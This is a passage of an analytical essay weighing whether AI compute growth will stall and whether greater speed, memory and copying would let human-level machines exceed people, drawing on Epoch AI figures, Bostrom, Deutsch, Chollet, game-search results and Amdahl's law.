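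According to Genewein and colleagues, computing per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year, spending on computing 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms 3-fold. Together, these raise effective computing about 11-fold a year, so a tenfold increase takes about 11 months. If chips stopped improving, it would take about 14 months, and if spending also stopped growing, just over two years. On these figures, better chips contribute the least of the three, so an end to their improvement alone would slow progress only moderately. Dettmers also expects diminishing returns from ideas, and his conclusion relies heavily on that less certain prediction.

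The claim in his title also depends on how he defines AGI. His definition requires a machine to do all human work, including physical work, and he argues that data for training robots is too expensive to collect. That argument doesn't apply to a machine that matches people only at intellectual tasks. He also holds that human intelligence has reached a physical limit, because a pregnant woman could not supply enough energy for a larger brain. That limit doesn't apply to machines, since the New Carlisle data centre can draw as much power as 50 million brains.

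### Fu's reply

Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California San Diego and a vice-president of the company Together AI, replied a week later in *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his case. Large training runs use only about 20 per cent of their chips' arithmetic capacity, and models answering users often use less than 10 per cent. Better software and 4-bit training could use more of that capacity. Existing models also lag behind the hardware because developers trained them on older chips, before clusters of 100,000 or more of the newest chips were ready.

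Developers can use only some of the unused capacity. Going from 20 per cent to full use would make training at most five times faster, and no real system reaches full use. As Dettmers points out, much of the arithmetic capacity is idle when a model is answering users, because the chips are waiting for data from memory. In the eight-chip example, one user occupies about 0.2 per cent of the arithmetic capacity, and 256 users together occupy about 22 per cent. The same chips can therefore serve more people by using the idle capacity, but this does little to speed up a single train of thought.

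NVIDIA's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* claims that 4-bit arithmetic trains a large model about 1.9 times faster than 8-bit arithmetic and lets models answer users up to 3 times faster. These are a manufacturer's figures, but they suggest that Fu was right to expect a further gain, and they are consistent with Dettmers's view that it can come only once.

### Testing the forecast in 2026

Dettmers's two years run until December 2027, but most of the evidence from the first year goes against him. Epoch AI reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while the record for power capacity has doubled every ten months (*AI energy use*). Over a year, that is 3.3 times the computing for 2.3 times the power, or about 1.4 times as much computing per watt. The comparison is rough because different sites sometimes hold the two records,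 but the result matches the long-run improvement of 40 per cent a year and shows no sign that chips have stalled.

Hardware has also improved in the respect that Dettmers considers most important. Epoch AI's index of how well chips run AI agents takes account of memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that world capacity on this index grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. Models improved a great deal over the same period, as their results in mathematics and unfamiliar games show. But in November 2026 Epoch AI tried six models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

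Dettmers's argument about cost has held up better. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing is quadrupling each year and OpenAI's is tripling, and that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Construction may also slow. If the record for power at one site kept doubling every ten months, it would reach about 3,600 megawatts by the spring of 2028, but the largest site on Epoch AI's list will have 2,263. The list includes only projects that have broken ground, so a larger one could still appear.

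Growth at this rate cannot last. After another ten years of it, a single site would draw more than 4,000 gigawatts, more than the world's average electricity output in the mid-2020s. Shortages of power, cooling and construction capacity would stop the growth long before then, and long before chips approached any limit set by physics.

In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) models how such shortages would affect the step from human-level to superhuman machines. He assumes, for illustration, that this step takes 100 times as much computing and that physical capacity grows by about 28 per cent a year. If the world already had eight times the computing needed for a human-level machine when software made one possible, the shortage would have no effect. If it had only twice as much as needed, machines would reach the human level on time but take longer to go beyond it.

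## Whether more speed and memory bring more ability

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three ways a machine could exceed people. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing system across many general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

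Bostrom calculates that a mind a million times faster than a person's could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. The physical world would seem almost frozen to it, so he expects it to prefer working with digital objects. He argues for the quality form of superintelligence by comparing people with other animals. Elephants have larger brains than people, so raw computing power does not seem to explain why only people do science.

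A human-level program could exceed human ability more easily through speed or numbers than through better thinking. With better hardware, engineers can run the same program faster or run more copies of it, without any new ideas about intelligence. Nobody knows whether more hardware alone would also improve the program's ideas.

### What copies can do together

Most of the six digital advantages that Genewein and colleagues list make a system faster or make it easier to build groups of systems. Copying may matter most, because people have to learn everything separately. If one surgeon needs fifteen years of training, so does the next, but every copy of a machine starts with all that the original knew. Genewein and colleagues suggest that a system could replay many lifetimes of experience to become a specialist. Its owners could then run as many copies as the work required and halt them afterwards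 without losing anything.

Copies could also share what they learn after being copied by averaging their weight changes. If a thousand copies of a legal assistant each handle different cases for a day, every copy learns from a thousand days of work, or nearly three years. The gain is smaller if the cases are alike, because the assistant would learn very little from the thousandth ordinary lease.

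Copies of a machine are more likely than people to make the same mistakes, so they may gain less from working as a group. If three people each answer a question correctly 70 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 78 per cent of the time. Three copies that always make the same mistakes are right only 70 per cent of the time. Genewein and colleagues attribute the success of human groups to working in parallel and specialising, and they consider it an open question how much a group of similar models gains from working together. Machine groups might be easier to manage, though, since a machine chief executive could talk to every employee directly.

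### Why ability might not level off at the human level

The simplest reason to expect a human-level machine to exceed people is that machine abilities are uneven. A machine becomes an AGI only when its weaker abilities reach the human level, and by then its stronger ones are far above that level. Genewein and colleagues therefore expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks.

They also draw on a theory of intelligence in which the human level has no special place. In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two of the paper's authors, proposed a score for any agent:

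score = sum of 2⁻ᴷ × V over all computable tasks

V is the reward the agent can expect to earn in a task, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the task. Simple tasks therefore count for more. A task with a 10-bit description has 1,024 times the weight of one with a 20-bit description. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable explanation of what it has observed and plans accordingly. No computer can run AIXI, but programs can approximate it, and the approximations improve with more computing power.

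This theory suggests that ability above the human level is possible, but not that machines would reach it easily. Genewein and colleagues note that with brute-force approximations of AIXI, the amount of computing needed for each equal gain in score grows very rapidly.

Their more practical argument is that even if each machine levelled off at one person's ability, its owners could run more of them. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that keeping up Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Training that many people takes years. Genewein and colleagues think a developer could start 20 times as many artificial researchers within hours by taking computers off other work, or within weeks by installing new ones.

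The same paper lists six kinds of limit on any intelligence. Physics limits computation, and logic leaves some questions that no procedure can answer. Neither has much effect on ordinary work. The other four matter more often: experiments run at the pace of the physical world, building things takes time and energy, measurements are incomplete, and some problems take too many steps to solve exactly.

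### Deutsch's universal explainers

Deutsch rejects the idea of a quality superintelligence. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that can be understood. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online discussion of the book, quotes his answer to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replies that if people lack only speed or memory, they can make up the difference with computers, as they long have with pencil and paper. He thinks that claiming they lack something no computer could supply amounts to an appeal to the supernatural.

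Deutsch applied the argument to machines in a conversation with the psychologist Steven Pinker, which Joseph Walker published as *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*. No machine can compute more than a universal Turing machine can, so he concludes that no program could be more than an AGI.

But two computers that can run the same programs can differ enormously in what they get done. A laptop from 2005 could in principle run a current language model, but if it had to read 100 gigabytes of weights from its hard drive for every token, at 50 megabytes per second, it would need about 11 hours to write a twenty-token sentence. Deutsch's argument from computation also does not show that everyone who could follow an explanation could have found it, because a universal computer only runs the programs it is given, while an explainer has to come up with the explanation.

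In the online discussion, one critic argues that a finite memory limits which theories a person can entertain, so a difference in the amount of memory becomes a difference in kind. Another says he could work out an enormous calculation by following rules in an endless notebook and still not understand the result. A defender of Deutsch answers that people can make more memory whenever they need it.

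In *David Deutsch* (2022), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel objected that people themselves seem to differ in what they can explain. He cited a survey in which 21 to 24 per cent of American adults could not do tasks such as adding up a bank deposit slip, and asked whether those adults could have created the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch said that so large a group could not all have defective brains. He attributed the difference to culture and to what people want enough to learn, and gave the example of a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never go through the process of learning it. Patel replied that identical twins raised apart have very similar IQ scores, with a correlation of about 0.8. Deutsch suggested that some unnoticed trait might lead different families to treat such twins alike. This is possible but looks like a strained explanation of so strong a correlation.

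Even if Deutsch is right about universality, machines could still exceed human ability. In a 2012 essay on the Oxford Martin School's website, he wrote that one exceptionally creative person can be thousands of times as productive as most people. If two people capable of understanding the same things can differ that much, a machine could exceed people by a similar margin without understanding anything they could not. Deutsch's remaining argument is that people could use the same hardware to speed up their own thinking. Patel doubted that anyone could expand a brain's speed and memory so easily, and nobody has yet done it.

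The AI researcher François Chollet, who designed the original ARC tests, also thinks human intelligence is close to a limit. In a post that Towell quotes in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns experience into models that work in new situations. He compares raising it to making a ball rounder: once the ball is nearly spherical, further improvement is marginal. He agrees that machines will have more speed and better recall, but says people can get most of that from external tools.

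Towell replies that a notebook adds storage but not the ability to relate many things at once. A person can write down 500 variables but can still think about only a handful at a time, and may miss a pattern that appears only when all 500 are considered together. His example is AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from interactions among all its parts. This is a good reason to think a large working memory could improve the quality of a machine's thinking as well as its speed. But the example also supports Chollet, because AlphaFold is itself an external tool. Biologists use its predictions every day, though none of them could follow the calculation.

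### Returns to thinking time

Board games provide the clearest measurements of what extra thinking is worth. Players' strength is measured in Elo points, and a player who is d points stronger than an opponent should score, on average,

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

of the available points. A lead of 100 points gives 64 per cent, and a lead of 400 gives 91 per cent.

In 1982, the computer scientist Ken Thompson tested versions of his chess machine Belle that differed only in how far ahead they searched. Searching five half-moves ahead instead of four added more than 300 rating points, but searching nine ahead instead of eight added only about 120. Each extra half-move means searching roughly six times as many positions, so the gain from doubling the thinking time fell from about 130 points to less than 50.

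Diminishing returns can still add up to a large advantage. A thousandfold speed-up is about ten doublings. If each doubling added 50 Elo points, the faster player would be 500 points stronger than an otherwise identical opponent, enough to score about 95 per cent. But the gain per doubling would probably keep shrinking, particularly in chess, where strong players often draw.

In Go, search adds even more. DeepMind reported in 2017 that AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 when it searched for five seconds per move, but only 3,055 when its neural network chose moves without search. By the Elo formula, the version without search would win about one game in 200,000 against the version with search.

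Search works this well only when good judgement guides it. Genewein and colleagues point out that strong chess programs examine a tiny fraction of the possible continuations, and that brute-force search fails even in chess. Training can also replace some of the search. In 2021, Andy Jones found that a program for the board game Hex could play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search if it was trained with ten times as much computing.

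Language models also benefit from longer thought. In 2024, OpenAI introduced o1, its first model trained to reason at length, and reported its results on a mathematics competition for American school students. The model solved 74 per cent of the problems with one attempt each, 83 per cent when it gave the most common of 64 answers, and 93 per cent when a scoring program ranked 1,000 answers. Ranking 1,000 answers removed nearly three-quarters of the errors made with a single attempt, but it took a thousand times as much computing.

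How much repeated attempts help depends on whether anyone can recognise a correct one. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, a hundred attempts give a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. If the model has no chance of solving the problem, more attempts will not help. In 2024, Bradley Brown and colleagues tested the effect of repeated attempts on real software faults. One model fixed 15.9 per cent of them with a single attempt, and 56 per cent when it had 250 attempts and only one needed to succeed. Automatic tests identified the correct fixes. On mathematics problems without such a check, the researchers chose the most common answer, and accuracy stopped improving after a few hundred attempts.

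Longer reasoning can even make a model's answers worse. In 2025, Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues gave models easy counting questions that contained irrelevant details. Some models did worse the longer they reasoned, because the details distracted them. Genewein and colleagues conclude that current models soon stop improving when given more time, and that longer reasoning alone would not turn a human-level machine into a superintelligence.

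People seem to make better use of long periods than models do, or at least they did in 2024. METR compared agents with human experts on seven tasks in AI research. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents. Models have improved greatly since then and can finish much longer tasks. But the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested in 2026 still committed to weak ideas within hours and left much of their budget unspent. A machine that did this would gain little from running a thousand times faster, because it would only reach the same weak ideas sooner.

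### What exceptional memory does for people

A few dozen people are known to remember almost every day of their adult lives. Given a date from decades ago, they can say what day of the week it was and what they did. If an excellent memory were enough to make someone more capable, these people should stand out in other ways too.

People with exceptional memory for events in their own lives mostly do not have better memory in general. Aurora LePort and colleagues tested 11 such people in 2012 and found that they were not consistently better than others on standard laboratory memory tests. In 2013, Lawrence Patihis and colleagues tried to induce false memories in 20 people with this ability and 38 without it. In one test, participants studied a list of related words and then had to say which words had been on it. Those with exceptional memory were just as likely as the others to falsely remember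 a related word that had not been on the list.

These people remember their own lives unusually well but do not recall everything exactly, so they are an imperfect model of a machine with perfect memory. The Russian journalist Solomon Shereshevsky came closer. The psychologist Alexander Luria studied him for decades and found no clear limit to the lists he could memorise. Yet Shereshevsky once learned a table of digits that began 1 2 3 4, 2 3 4 5, 3 4 5 6 without noticing the pattern. He also found it hard to recognise faces because he noticed how much they changed. He is only one case, and his memory may not have caused these difficulties.

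In *The Persistence and Transience of Memory* (2017), the neuroscientists Blake Richards and Paul Frankland argue on theoretical grounds that forgetting can be useful, because memory exists to support good decisions, not to preserve the past. They propose that forgetting reduces the influence of outdated information and stops people from relying too heavily on the details of particular events, much as engineers deliberately restrict a neural network so that it learns general patterns.

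Forgetting can help an animal adapt to change. Suppose an animal finds food at one tree for 100 days, and then the food moves to another tree. If the animal gives all its memories equal weight, it will not prefer the new tree until the 101st day after the move, whereas if it remembers only the last ten days, it will prefer the new tree after six days.

A machine could still keep the full record, give old entries little weight, and go back to them if the food returned to the first tree. Richards and Frankland's argument is therefore a reason to be careful about how a machine uses its memory, rather than to give it less. Perfect storage is an advantage if the machine has the judgement to tell which records matter.

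### When thinking is only part of the work

Even a machine whose thinking improved greatly with speed would still spend time on other things. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that speeding up one part of a job has a limited effect on the whole. If a fraction p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest does not change, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a project takes 100 days, 80 spent on thinking and 20 on laboratory work. A machine that thinks 100 times faster finishes the thinking in 0.8 days, so the project takes 20.8 days and runs 4.8 times faster. Infinitely fast thought would make it only 5 times faster. If 99 of the 100 days were spent on thinking, the same machine would finish the project about 50 times faster.

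Amdahl's law assumes that the project stays the same, but a fast thinker could reorganise it. In the example, the machine might spend 8 days doing ten times as much thinking as a person would, and use the extra thought to choose better experiments. If it then needed only 2 days of laboratory work, the project would take 10 days, a tenfold speed-up. Genewein and colleagues list better hypotheses and fewer experiments among the things that could keep research from slowing down. They also warn that artificial researchers would have to wait for larger and larger experiments, including some that run entirely on computers.

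Software shows both the gains and the limits, because so much of the work is digital. Genewein and colleagues cite the 500,000-line translation of a program called Bun, which took AI systems under two weeks. Translation suits a fast machine unusually well. The old program already defines what the new one should do, so people have little to decide about what to build. Many parts can also be translated at the same time, and computers can test the result.

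Gains are smaller where people still have to make those decisions. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but releases of finished software by only 30 per cent, and downloads did not rise to match, MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. If coding had become 2.8 times faster and nothing else had changed, Amdahl's law would imply that coding made up only about 36 per cent of the work of making a release. This estimate is rough because 180 per cent is the largest effect they found, and more coding activity does not necessarily mean faster coding. The remaining work may include deciding what to make and reviewing the code. Machines might take over much of that too, but this would not give people more hours to use new software.

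### Which tasks gain most

Extra speed and memory help most when solving a problem takes mainly thought, when its parts can be worked on separately, and when a computer can check the answer. The table compares several kinds of work.

| Task | What speed and memory add | What holds the work back |
|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | many more attempts, with automatic checking of formal proofs | choosing theorems worth proving |
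| Reviewing a large set of documents | reading all of them in hours | finding and combining the relevant facts |
| Planning delivery routes | better approximate answers | the number of possible routes |
| Developing a medicine | more and better candidates | trials in living people |
| Forecasting the weather | more detailed simulations | errors in measurement that grow |
| Explaining an ancient collapse | comparison of more theories | evidence that no longer exists |

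For some problems, even enormous speed adds little. Suppose someone wants the best selection from a set of parcels, and the only sure method is to check every combination. Each extra parcel doubles the number of combinations, so a computer a million times faster can handle only about 20 more parcels in the same time (2²⁰ is just over a million). But in practice, good approximations are often available. Genewein and colleagues note that no machine will play provably perfect chess, but a machine can beat every person without doing so.

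More speed and memory help less with unpredictable systems, because the missing information is outside the machine. In weather forecasting, small errors in the initial measurements grow until they ruin the forecast. If errors doubled every two days, halving the initial ones would extend the useful forecast by two days, and making them a thousand times smaller would extend it by about twenty. The real gain would be smaller, because errors in the smallest movements of the air grow much faster. Meteorologists generally put the limit for daily forecasts at about two weeks. Once a simulation is good enough, a faster computer with the same measurements produces the same forecast sooner. Economies and societies are probably even harder to predict, since people react to forecasts about themselves.

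A machine cannot speed up experiments on living things by thinking faster. Pinker gave the example of a clinical trial, and Walker records that Deutsch agreed. Deutsch also concluded that machines could not improve their own hardware explosively, because that requires experiments too. If trials took six years of a ten-year project to develop a medicine, instant thought would shorten the project to six years, which would be valuable to patients but is a speed-up of only 1.7 times.

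Existing data can sometimes replace new experiments. AlphaFold predicts in minutes a protein structure that might take a laboratory months to determine, but it learned from about 170,000 structures that biologists had worked out over half a century. Where such data don't exist, a faster machine has to collect them or wait for someone else to.

Alexander Lerchner, another author of the DeepMind paper, suspects the problem goes deeper than missing data. He argues that systems trained on human writing may be confined to human concepts. The paper considers it highly improbable that a current model would arrive at general relativity if it had trained instead on an equal amount of text from before Newton. That seems right, but it does not show that the model would lack an ability people have. Newton's theory of gravity built on Kepler's laws, which Kepler had worked out from Tycho Brahe's decades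 of observations of the planets. A much faster thinker in 1500 would have needed those observations too.
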